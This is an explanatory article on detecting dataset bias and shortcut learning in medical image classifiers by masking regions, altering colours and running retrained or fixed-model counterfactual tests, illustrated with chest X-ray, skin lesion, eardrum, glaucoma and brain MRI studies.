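# Testing medical image datasets for bias with edited images: masking, colour saturation and other counterfactual experiments

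## Why edit medical images to look for dataset bias

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest radiograph or a close-up photograph of a mole, and returns a score for how likely the image is to show a disease. Developers build it from a dataset of images labelled, for example, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". These images can also reflect how people collected them. If most of the pneumonia images come from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from another, any difference between the two hospitals' machines helps to predict the label, and a classifier can predict accurately without using the lungs. One way to check for this is to hide the diseased area, change the colours, or add or remove an object, and then measure whether the predictions change.

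### How a classifier learns

Most of these classifiers are neural networks, which are formulas with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn pixel values into a score. During training, the network scores a batch of labelled images, a formula measures how far the scores are from the labels, and an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Before training, developers divide the images into one part for adjusting the parameters, another for choosing settings and deciding when to stop, and a test set that they keep out of training. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network with 6,963,081 parameters in this way. Wherever the data identified patients, they kept all of a patient's radiographs in the same part, so that recognising a patient could not improve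 the network's results.

During training, a model can use any pattern of pixels that lowers its error, whether or not the pattern has anything to do with the lungs. The labels can also be poor. In the big public chest X-ray collections, software extracted most labels from radiologists' written reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report in which the radiologist found no sign of pneumonia, although the software labelled the image as pneumonia.

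### Dataset bias and shortcuts

Dataset bias here means a pattern in how people collected or labelled the images that links the label to something other than the disease. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give the idea a precise form. They split an image into features that the disease causes (call them z) and features that reflect which group the patient belongs to (call them a). With y for the label, a dataset is unbiased if

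p(y | z) = p(y | z, a)

for every image. In words: once the disease features are known, the group features add nothing to the prediction of the label. Jones and Glocker have attributes such as age, sex and race in mind, but the equation works just as well with the hospital or the camera in that place.

They describe several ways the equality can fail. Clinics may scan patients at different stages of the disease, the disease may be more common in one group, or the labelling may differ, for example when software reads reports in one language better than in another. In each case, even a "perfect" model, one that makes no errors on its own dataset, would reproduce the bias, so improving the network would not remove it.

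A shortcut is a clue that predicts the label in one dataset but is not a sign of the disease and may fail elsewhere. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) notes other names for much the same thing, including spurious correlations, confounders and "Clever Hans behavior". Networks tend to learn the easiest clue that works, which researchers call simplicity bias. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) repeats the stock example of a network that learns to detect grass when its developers wanted it to detect cows. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites a medical case in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip fracture labels with perfect accuracy.

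### Measuring performance: AUC, internal and external testing

These studies usually measure performance by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a classifier gives three diseased images the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two healthy images 0.6 and 0.2. The diseased image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy image, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.0.

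The AUC depends only on the order of a model's scores, which makes it convenient for comparing models. Rafferty and Rajan object that it is a poor guide to how a model would perform in a clinic, where someone has to choose a threshold and accept the resulting false alarms and missed cases.

The result also depends on where the test images come from. Internal testing uses held-out images from the same source as the training images, while external testing uses images from another source. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven kinds of network on each of four public chest X-ray collections and tested each one on all four. A DenseNet161 network trained on the Spanish collection PadChest had an AUC of 0.944 on held-out PadChest images, but its AUC on three American collections was 0.814, 0.646 and 0.578.

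A fall of that size suggests that the network may have learned something specific to its training hospital. It doesn't measure how much the network relies on shortcuts, because patients, diseases and labelling rules also differ between hospitals. The AUC can also rise on images from another hospital. Rafferty and Rajan trained a ResNet101 network on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, and its AUC was 0.816 on CheXpert and 0.880 on PadChest.

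### A high score from the wrong evidence

The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues gives a clear example of dataset bias. They pooled radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, with radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. A network trained on the pooled images reached an AUC of 0.931 on the combined internal test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test images alone and 0.733 on the NIH test images alone.

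A model can score higher on a mixture of two hospitals' images than on either hospital's alone, because it can use the difference in their pneumonia rates. Suppose a rule ignores the picture and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. The test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At the pneumonia rates above, roughly 73 of every 100 diseased–healthy pairs consist of a diseased image from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH, and the rule ranks all of those correctly. About 25 pairs come from a single hospital, so they tie and count half. The rule gets the remaining 2 wrong, giving an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues reported 0.861 for exactly this rule, so knowing only the hospital is enough to get most of the way from chance (0.5) to the model's 0.931.

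That the rule would work does not prove that the network followed it. Zech and colleagues supplied two further pieces of evidence. A separate network, trained to name the hospital, was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Then they built artificial training pools of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the overall pneumonia rate fixed at 5%, and varied only how the cases were split:

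| Pneumonia rate in the training pool | Internal AUC | External AUC (Indiana) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on images from Indiana. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia images, so its figures are rough, but a performance gap of 0.26 is well beyond the statistical error.

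The score of 0.931 alone would have revealed none of this. External testing indicated a problem (the original pooled network scored 0.815 in Indiana) but didn't identify the clue behind it. The researchers found some of the possible clues only by going through the images by hand. For instance, they discovered that Mount Sinai's emergency department used another manufacturer's machines and stored its radiographs with black and white reversed.

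External testing can also miss a shortcut completely. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube. Zech and colleagues point out that a network that detects the tube could therefore do well at many hospitals and still miss a collapsed lung in a newly arrived patient who has no tube yet.

Heatmaps, which colour the regions that most influenced a prediction, are the obvious alternative to editing images, but they can mislead. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* recounts an experiment by Hill and colleagues, whose network predicted from knee X-rays, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoid refried beans. Those predictions came with heatmaps too. Editing is more direct because researchers can remove the suspected clue, or everything except it, and measure the effect.

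### From naming datasets to destroying information

The idea grew out of work on ordinary photographs. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took 1,000 images from each of twelve popular collections and trained a simple classifier to tell which collection an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. The collections might just have shown different scenes, such as city streets or countryside, so they cropped images from five collections to show only cars and tested whether the bias remained. The classifier was still right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Side views were overrepresented in one collection and racing cars in another.

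Dataset bias persists in larger collections. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the test of identifying which collection an image came from, using modern networks and three huge internet collections. They got 84.7% accuracy, where guessing gives 33.3%. When they instead drew the "collections" at random from a single source, the network could only memorise individual images, so its success on the real collections reflects differences between them.

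The task is even easier for chest radiographs. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, sampled 100,000 images from each of four collections, cropped them to the lungs and blacked out the upper corners, where markers usually sit. Their best network reached an F1 score (a measure that combines misses and false alarms) of 99.3 out of 100. It still reached 99.0 when they removed everything except the lungs and heart.

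These results show that images carry a signature of their source, but that signature becomes a shortcut only if the source also predicts the diagnosis. In Zech and colleagues' balanced pool, the radiographs came from the same two hospitals as before, but knowing the hospital no longer helped predict the diagnosis, and the internal and external scores nearly matched. Finding out whether a dataset's *disease* labels can be predicted from the wrong evidence therefore requires running the test on those labels.

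Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, proposed a "counterfactual experiment" that removes the meaningful information from skin lesion images in stages and measures how far performance drops. In a dataset without bias, the AUC should fall towards 0.5 as the lesion, its outline and its size disappear, but in their experiment it stayed well above 0.5. They acknowledged that this reasoning could fail if the edges of the images still held medically useful information. They thought this unlikely, because the images no longer showed the features on dermatologists' checklists.

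They trained new networks on the damaged images, so their experiment examined the dataset rather than a classifier already in use. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the difference between inspecting data and inspecting a model.

The term "counterfactual" is still used, but its meaning has broadened. *Towards reliable use of artificial intelligence to classify otitis media* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) reports two "counterfactual experiments" on photographs of the eardrum. One covered the eardrum with a black ellipse. The other predicted the diagnosis from a few summary measurements of colour, without altering any images.

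### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

The same word has two other established uses in this area, which are easy to confuse. For example, a classifier might give a high score for collapsed lung to a radiograph of a patient who has both a collapsed lung and a chest tube.

Bissoto and colleagues used "counterfactual" to mean an edited input. A researcher paints out the tube or the lungs and runs the altered image through a classifier. The researcher can choose any edit, and the result need not look like a real radiograph.

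One kind of counterfactual experiment uses a computer to search for the smallest change to a radiograph that would bring the classifier's score below the threshold and so flip its prediction. The idea comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) connects such statements to the work of the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who judged an "if" sentence by the possible worlds closest to the actual one. This kind of explanation describes the classifier and, as Wachter and colleagues stress, requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world. For a radiograph, the smallest change might be a scatter of pixels that means nothing to a doctor.

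In the causal sense, a counterfactual image shows what a patient's radiograph would have looked like if, for example, the lung had never collapsed. The chest tube would also be absent, since doctors inserted it because of the collapse. The patient might never have been in hospital, so the X-ray machine might have been different too. Working out these changes requires a structural causal model, a set of assumptions about which factors cause which others. Jones and Glocker use this kind of model to define dataset bias.

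Image generators can change more than the feature they are asked to change. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) adds a finding to a real chest radiograph from a written instruction. When the instruction was to add fluid in the lungs, an enlarged heart also appeared in 92% of cases. That is a defect if the aim is to change one thing at a time, but it may be more accurate as a causal counterfactual, because a failing heart often produces both.

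Masked images, in which part of the picture is hidden by replacing its pixels, are edited inputs. Covering an eardrum with a black ellipse is far from the smallest change that would alter a prediction, and no ear, healthy or infected, would have produced the resulting picture. If a classifier trained and tested on such images still separates infected ears from healthy ones, the pixels outside the ellipse must carry information about the label. Masking cannot show how the same ear would have looked without the infection.

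## Which images are edited: the training set, the test set or both

Xu and colleagues trained new networks on their photographs with the eardrum covered. This was a retrained test, in which a new model is trained and tested on edited images to show what information the edited dataset still holds. They could instead have run a fixed-model test by showing the edited photographs to networks trained on unedited ones, to see how those particular networks respond.

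### Two clues and two models

Suppose half the photographs in a skin dataset show melanomas and half show harmless moles. The look of the lesion indicates the correct label in 90% of the photographs. Doctors laid a ruler beside 80% of the melanomas and 20% of the moles, so the presence or absence of a ruler indicates the correct label in 80% of the photographs. Model X uses only the lesion, and model Y uses only the ruler.

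Suppose a researcher hides the lesion in every image and trains a new model on the result. The new model can still learn to use the ruler, so its accuracy is 80%. It would be 80% whether the clinic had been using X or Y, because neither was tested. If the researcher instead tests the existing models on the masked images, X's accuracy falls to 50% because the lesion it relies on is hidden, while Y's stays at 80%.

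The retrained test can show that a dataset contains a misleading clue, while the fixed-model test shows whether a particular model relies on it. A clinic that confused the two might drop model X because of the retrained result, although X ignores rulers. A developer who tested only X might conclude that the dataset was safe, train another network on it and end up with Y, which relies on rulers.

### The grid of designs

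Researchers can train a model on full or edited images and then test it on either, which gives four designs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Meaning of a high score | Meaning of a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | Something in the images predicts the label | The model learned no useful clue |
| Full | Edited | This model can do without what the edit removed | The model needed what the edit removed, or the edited images confused it |
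| Edited | Edited | What remains in the images predicts the label | The new model found no useful clue in what remains |
| Edited | Full | A clue learned from the remainder also works in ordinary images | The model learned no such clue, or ordinary images look too different from its training images |

Each design has a second version, in which the test images come from another source. A high score there means that the model's clue works in both places. A low score means that the clue is local, or that the patients, cameras or labels differ. To see this in the example, suppose that a second clinic sees the same mix of lesions but lays rulers beside them at random:

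| Design | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Model X, full images | 90% | 90% |
| Model Y, full images | 80% | 50% |
| Model X, lesion hidden | 50% | 50% |
| Model Y, lesion hidden | 80% | 50% |
| New model trained and tested with the lesion hidden | 80% | 50% |
| New model trained with the lesion hidden, tested on full images | 80% | 50% |

The last row assumes that the new model does not use the lesion when it is visible again. If the second clinic used rulers in the same way as the first, every figure in its column would match the first clinic's.

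Training and testing on full images is the ordinary way to evaluate a classifier, and it produced the pneumonia network's score of 0.931.

A low score in a fixed-model test is ambiguous. A network that was never trained on radiographs with a blacked-out centre may fail because the fill is unfamiliar, even if it didn't need the hidden region. A high score is easier to interpret, since the model reached the right answers without that region, as long as the shape of the mask didn't reveal the label.

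A model retrained on edited images can adapt to the fill, and testing it on a second source helps to show whether the clues it learned are specific to the first. Xu and colleagues trained a DenseNet161 network on photographs from Ohio in which the eardrum was almost entirely covered. Its AUC was 0.95 on Ohio images but 0.46 on images from Chile and 0.50 on images from Türkiye, so what it had learned was specific to the Ohio images. Bissoto and colleagues got a different result with skin lesions. They trained networks on masked images from the ISIC Archive, a large international collection, and tested them on masked images from a teaching atlas. Performance dropped, as it did with unmasked images, but the networks still classified surprisingly well, so some of the clues outside the lesion seem to be present in both collections.

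Training on edited images and testing on unedited ones is the rarest design. *Noise or Signal* (2020) used it with everyday photographs in nine classes. Models trained only on the backgrounds classified about 40–50% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so they could still use the background when the object was present.

In *Mask of truth* (2024), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues edited both the training and test sets. They made five versions of a chest X-ray dataset: the full images, two versions without the lungs and two with only the lungs, cut along either the outline of the lungs or a surrounding box. They trained networks on each version and tested them on all five. They also tested every network on full radiographs from another source, and the results for effusion (fluid around the lungs) show how hard such scores are to interpret. The mean AUC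 was 0.72 for networks trained on full images, 0.63 for those trained without the lungs and 0.53 for those trained on the lungs alone.

The lungs-only networks were trained on cut-out lungs on a black background and then tested on whole radiographs, so their results don't show that the lungs hold almost no information about effusion. The 0.63 result also doesn't prove that a shortcut carried over to the other source, because the fluid can lie outside the lung mask.

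### A case where the two tests disagree

Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, ran both kinds of test on a public collection of 7,216 brain MRI images. The labels were three types of tumour and "no tumour", so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. Networks trained on full images were right about 95% of the time. Blacking out everything except the brain lowered their accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, while blacking out the brain lowered it to between 26% and 40%.

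These results suggest that the networks hardly used the background. Asare then trained simple classifiers on the background alone, using features from networks that had never been trained on this collection. These classifiers reached 84.1–88.5%, not far below the 91.5–93.8% the same method reached on full images. The dataset therefore had a strong clue outside the brain, although the trained networks made little use of it.

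One reason is that the collection merges three older ones, and almost all the "no tumour" images came from one of them. It cannot be the only reason, because a classifier that recognised every "no tumour" image by its source and guessed among the three tumour types would be right only 50% of the time. Near-duplicates probably helped, since 36% of the test images had one in the training data. The blacked-out region also kept its outline, which may have revealed the angle of the slice.

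In the fixed-model results, the small loss of accuracy without the background is stronger evidence than the large loss without the brain. The large loss could be partly due to the strangeness of the edited images, but a network that keeps 94% accuracy without the background doesn't need it. The network might still use the background when it is present, if the brain and the background usually support the same answer.

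### How much of the performance survives

A simple index makes results from different datasets easier to compare:

surviving share = (AUC masked − 0.5) / (AUC full − 0.5)

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so subtracting 0.5 from an AUC shows how much better than guessing a network did. On the Ohio photographs, the DenseNet161 network had an AUC of 1.00 when trained and tested on full images and 0.95 with the eardrum covered, so it kept 0.45/0.50, or 90%, of its advantage over guessing. On the Turkish photographs, the AUC for the same kind of network fell from 0.88 to 0.59, so it kept 24%.

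The index is only an illustration. When the full-image AUC is close to 0.5, a small error in either AUC changes the share a lot, and the share can exceed 100%. Sourget and colleagues retrained and tested models on edited eye photographs labelled for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for it at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.68 for full images, 0.58 without the disc and 0.78 with only the disc, giving shares of 44% and 156%. Isolating the disc may have made the task easier to learn from a small dataset, but it also made the disc's size obvious, which is not in itself a sign of glaucoma.

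If 44% survives without the disc, it doesn't follow that the disc accounts for the other 56%, because these shares need not add up to 100%. In the ruler example, suppose that errors in the lesion cue and the ruler cue are independent, and that a model uses both cues as well as possible. It ranks images with a suspicious lesion and a ruler highest, then those with only the suspicious lesion, then those with only the ruler, then those with neither. Its AUC is about 0.95. A new model trained with the lesion hidden has an AUC of 0.80, and one trained with the ruler hidden has 0.90. The surviving shares are 66% and 88%, which add up to 154%.

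The total exceeds 100% because the clues usually agree and either can therefore replace the other. If they agreed in every image, hiding either one would not reduce performance, and the shares would add up to 200%.

The total of the surviving shares can also be too low. If photographs were taken from varying distances and the only sign of melanoma were the lesion's true size, a model would need both the lesion and a ruler for scale. Hiding either one would leave it nothing to learn, so both shares would be zero. A surviving share measures how well a model can perform using only the rest of the image, not how much each region contributes when the whole image is visible.

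### Sufficient and necessary regions

The logical terms "sufficient" and "necessary" make redundancy easier to discuss. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines them for a fixed model and a single image. Let f(x) be the model's score for image x, and let S be a region of the image.

- S is sufficient if keeping S and replacing everything else leaves the average score within a small tolerance of f(x).
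- S is necessary if replacing S and keeping everything else brings the average score within a small tolerance of the model's baseline, which is its average score when everything is replaced.

The averages are over many possible replacements drawn from a reference set of images, so both definitions depend on the choice of fill as well as on the model.

For model X, the lesion is both sufficient and necessary. Another model might give a high score if it detects either a suspicious lesion or a ruler. In a photograph containing both, each clue is sufficient and neither is necessary. A researcher who hid only one of them would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the model ignores it. To discover that the model uses both, the researcher has to hide each clue separately and then both together.

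Some researchers measure necessity and sufficiency by searching for changes that flip the prediction. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) treats a feature as more necessary the more often changing it alone alters the output. It treats a feature as sufficient if changing all the others never alters the output while that feature is held fixed.

The terms "sufficient" and "necessary" can also describe a dataset. A region is sufficient if a new model trained on that region alone does as well as one trained on full images, and necessary if a new model trained without it performs no better than chance. Bissoto and colleagues were in effect asking whether the lesion was necessary in this sense when they expected the AUC to fall towards 0.5 as they removed it.

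A region that is sufficient for one model can be useless to another. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, took small everyday photographs in ten classes, used a trained network to choose the 5% of pixels in each that best supported its prediction, and blacked out the rest. People could make little sense of what remained, but the network classified these remnants as accurately as full images. New networks trained only on such remnants did nearly as well as networks trained on full images.

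They then tested other networks on the remnants chosen with one network. The network used to choose them classified 94.8% of them correctly, but a second network of the same design, trained separately on the same data, classified only 25.8% correctly. If two networks with the same design and training data can rely on such different pixels, a model retrained on masked radiographs may well use clues that the original did not.

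### The case for retraining, and the objection

The best-known argument for retraining comes from work on heatmaps. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) wanted to check whether the pixels that a heatmap marks as important really are. The usual check was to remove those pixels and see how far the model's accuracy fell. They objected that accuracy might fall because the edited images look unlike the ones the model was trained on, rather than because information was lost. A model treats pixels replaced with an average colour as uninformative only if it has learned to do so.

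ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", edits both the training and the test images. It replaces the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest with the average colour. Researchers then train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five times to average out chance differences, and measure the accuracy. A better heatmap should cause a larger drop in accuracy.

Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining by replacing 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, in images from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Networks trained on the original images were right 76.68% of the time on those images but 0.5% of the time on the edited ones. Networks retrained on edited images were right 63.53% of the time on such images. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from unfamiliar input rather than lost information.

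They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which were informative, and removed the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy started to fall early, as if the useless features mattered, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone. They acknowledged that ROAR has trouble with redundancy, because accuracy may not drop until every feature carrying the same information has been removed.

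The damage a mask does depends partly on its shape, so the 63.53% doesn't show that masks in general do little damage. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) removed 90% of the area of bird photographs and retrained the model. Accuracy was about 62% with scattered pixels removed, but about 5% with a single rectangle removed. Neighbouring pixels are so alike that the remaining scattered pixels can substitute for the missing ones, whereas a rectangle removes whole parts of the bird. Masks over lungs or lesions also remove a continuous block, so they are more like the rectangle than the scattered pixels.

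Critics of ROAR object that it evaluates the wrong model. Hooker and colleagues concede that the retrained network is not the one whose heatmap they wanted to check. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) go further in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that a single trained model's confidence undoubtedly dropped because someone replaced part of the input. If the model had been trained on such inputs, they write, "we would be talking about a different model".

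Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, explain how this distorts the results. A trained model may not use every informative feature, and it may ignore some completely when features are redundant. A correct heatmap doesn't mark the ignored features, so they stay in the image when the marked ones are removed. The retrained network learns them and scores well, and its high score is wrongly taken as evidence that the heatmap is inaccurate.

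This objection is serious if the aim is to explain a particular model. It is much weaker when a model is retrained to test a dataset, because a clue that the original model did not use is still worth finding if the next model might use it. The objection also applies when someone cites a retrained result as evidence about a classifier already in use.

Hase and colleagues also describe a problem with fixed-model tests. A model's response to a kind of input that was absent from its training depends partly on accidents, such as the random initial values of its parameters. They propose including edited inputs in the original training. They tried this with text classifiers, adding to each training batch a copy of every text with most of its words replaced. The models became much more robust to missing words and lost only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average. Researchers can then run a fixed-model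 test using a kind of input the model was trained on, but only if its developers planned for this before training.

Cai and colleagues offer a compromise for existing models. They keep the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, remove the others and retrain only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. A chest X-ray classifier could be tested the same way, by retraining its final layer on images without the lungs. If the AUC recovered, the network's existing features would capture a clue outside the lungs, although the original final layer may have given that clue little weight.

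## How a mask is made: region, outline and fill

To mask an image, a researcher finds the region of interest, decides how closely to follow its outline, and chooses what to replace the hidden pixels with. A poor choice at any step can leave signs of disease in an image that should have none, or add a clue that has nothing to do with the patient.

### Finding the region

Experts can trace the region by hand. In Chákṣu, the collection of 1,345 eye photographs used for the glaucoma results above, five experts labelled the images and outlined the optic disc. Experts' outlines differ, so Sourget and colleagues used outlines merged by STAPLE, an algorithm that estimates the true outline and each expert's reliability at the same time.

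Tracing organs by hand is too slow for 100,000 radiographs, so researchers train a segmentation model, a network that marks each pixel as inside or outside an organ. For *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* (2021), Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues trained one on a public set of outlined lungs plus 1,115 radiographs they labelled themselves. Its Dice score on test images was 0.974. This score is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, so identical outlines score 1.

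Segmentation can score well on average and still make different errors on sick and healthy patients. Pneumonia blurs the border of the lung, and Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues warn that segmentation may fail more often on those images. The masks themselves would then help to predict the label. They checked for this by covering the lungs with rectangles instead, and found no significant difference in the results for PadChest. Automatic quality checks help, but they miss some faulty masks. Sourget and colleagues discarded lung masks with a low estimated quality and still found one that extended outside the chest.

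The simplest method is to put the same box in the centre of every image. The box can't reveal anything about the patient, but it can leave part of the lungs uncovered because patients differ in size and position.

### The lung that standard masks leave out

A mask can match an expert's outline perfectly and still miss a good deal of lung, because a radiograph is a flat projection and parts of the lungs lie behind the heart and the domes of the diaphragm. *SCAN* (2017), which describes a segmentation network, uses a common definition of the lung fields as the pixels where X-rays pass through lung but not through the heart, the aorta, the tissue between the lungs or anything below the diaphragm.

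Bombiński, Szatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Underestimation of lung regions on chest X-ray segmentation masks*, measured how much of the lungs this definition leaves out. They took CT scans of 55 healthy people and turned each into a synthetic radiograph by averaging it from front to back. Two radiologists outlined the lungs in the three-dimensional scan and, separately, on the flat image in the usual way. The researchers then extended the flat outline through the full depth of the chest and calculated how much of the lungs lay outside it.

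On average, the standard mask missed 27.3% of the lung volume (22.8% on the right and 32.9% on the left). The average person in the study had about 4.9 litres of lung, and the mask missed about 1.3 litres of it. In one person it missed about 40%.

The two radiologists' flat outlines agreed closely, with a median Dice score of 0.972, but they were following the same convention, so their agreement didn't reveal the missing lung. Bombiński and colleagues note that conventions differ among published masks, with some stopping at the edge of the heart and others continuing to the aorta or the spine. Including the lung behind the heart seems to be more accurate. In *A Generic Approach to Lung Field Segmentation from Chest Radiographs* (2018), lung area on a radiograph correlated more strongly with lung volume on CT when the outline included that part (0.86) than when it didn't (0.80).

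If a new classifier can still detect pneumonia when the lungs are hidden, it may have found a shortcut, or it may have found pneumonia behind the heart. A wider mask makes the second explanation less likely. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes a mask that starts with the smallest convex shape containing both lungs and the heart, extends downwards to cover the recesses where fluid collects, and is widened all round by 2.5% of the image size. In three collections, it covered on average between 96.3% and 99.0% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal. But it also hides the heart, so a test that uses it can't separate clues in the lungs from clues in the heart.

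The opposite test keeps the lungs and hides everything else, but a tight mask can cut away signs of disease. Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) widened their lung masks by either 15 pixels (tight) or 50 pixels (loose) and trained networks to detect five abnormalities. The tight masks consistently lowered performance compared with full images, and the loose masks recovered part of the loss. We can't tell from the scores alone whether this recovery came from signs of disease, useful context or a shortcut in the strip around the lungs.

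### The Chákṣu experiment: when the outline is the clue

A mask that follows an organ's exact outline hides every pixel of the organ but preserves its shape and size. The glaucoma experiment shows how easy this is to miss.

What matters to doctors is not the size of the disc but how much of it the cup, a hollow in its centre, takes up. Besides the three versions of the photographs described earlier, Sourget and colleagues made two that they cut along a box around the disc:

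| Version of the photographs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full image | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, exact outline | 0.78 |
| Only the disc, surrounding box | 0.64 |
| Disc hidden, exact outline | 0.58 |
| Disc hidden, surrounding box | 0.44 |

The networks did best when the photograph showed only the disc, and were close to guessing when the disc was hidden. From these results alone, a reader would probably conclude that the networks had learned to read the disc as a doctor does.

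The researchers then tested whether the networks trained on the disc alone were responding to its size. Without changing the networks, they enlarged the masks of the glaucoma photographs only, so that these showed a slightly larger patch of the eye. The AUC rose from 0.78 to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement tested and stayed there at every larger size. The networks now almost always ranked the glaucoma photographs above the healthy ones, although the eyes and their labels had not changed.

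The networks had evidently learned to give a larger visible patch a higher glaucoma score. It is harder to tell how much of the original 0.78 came from disc size, because the enlargement matched the label perfectly and natural differences in disc size would not. The enlargement also exposed a ring of tissue around the disc that was never visible in training, which may have affected the scores too.

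Networks trained with the disc hidden behaved similarly. Their AUC rose as the masks over the glaucoma discs grew, and began to fall only once the masks were very large. Because the disc was hidden, the networks were most likely using the size of the black patch as a clue.

Disc size varies between populations, so a model that relies on it would tend to raise false alarms in groups with large discs and miss glaucoma in groups with small ones. Sourget and colleagues point out that doctors sometimes make the same mistake.

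Replacing the exact outline with a box removes the disc's shape, and the disc-only AUC was lower with a box, at 0.64. But a box fitted to each disc still has that disc's height and width. To remove size as well, the box must have the same dimensions in every image.

The same problem affects brain scans, where researchers routinely erase the skull and leave only the brain. Wargnier Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024), in *An unexpected confounder*, describe how a network can then classify scans by brain shape. Standard processing stretches or rotates each brain as a whole, so its individual contour remains. They report that the effect disappears when they instead warp every brain to a common contour.

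### Measuring what a mask gives away

A direct way to measure the leak is to train a classifier on the masks alone, as plain silhouettes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, did this with small everyday photographs in ten classes, using masks that covered the pixels a heatmap had marked as important. A network given only the masks was right almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for one given the full photographs. Those masks were far more intricate than the outline of a lung, so the figure is weak evidence about radiographs, but the same check can be run on any mask.

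They also worked out when such a leak affects the result. Write x′ for the edited image, y for the label and m for the mask, and let I(a; b) be the mutual information between two things, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Then

I(x′; y) = I(x′; y | m) + I(m; y) − I(m; y | x′)

The left side is the total information about the label in the edited image. The first term on the right is the information the visible pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the researcher wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The last is the information the mask would add beyond the edited image. With a flat black fill, the mask is visible in the image, so the last term is zero and the second counts in full. A fill that blends in makes the mask harder to recover, so the last term cancels part of the second.

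### Choosing the fill

No fill is neutral. The common ones fail in different ways:

| Fill | Does hidden content survive? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Black | No | Sharp border; the outline is obvious |
| Average colour | No | Softer border, but the outline is still easy to recover |
| Random noise | No | A texture unlike any tissue |
| Blur | Partly | Large shapes and overall brightness remain |
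| Average of neighbouring pixels, plus a little noise | No | Leaves a smooth patch when the hidden area is large |
| Inpainting with a generative model | Not directly | The model may redraw what the mask hid |

Blur is risky because a high score afterwards may only mean that the model can still use the blurred evidence. Inpainting, which researchers also use to remove single objects such as chest drains, has the less obvious flaw that it can paint back the feature that was masked. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) gives the example of a dog with its snout hidden, where inpainting would most likely fill the gap with another snout.

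An unfamiliar fill is mainly a danger in fixed-model tests. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out scattered squares in a photograph of a flatworm, and ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified the result as a crossword puzzle. When they blacked out half of each image at random across a large collection, its predictions shifted towards mazes, crosswords and cartons. The model responds to the patch itself as if it were part of the scene, which they call missingness bias. Predictions changed quickly even when they hid the least relevant parts first, so the loss of useful information can't be the main cause.

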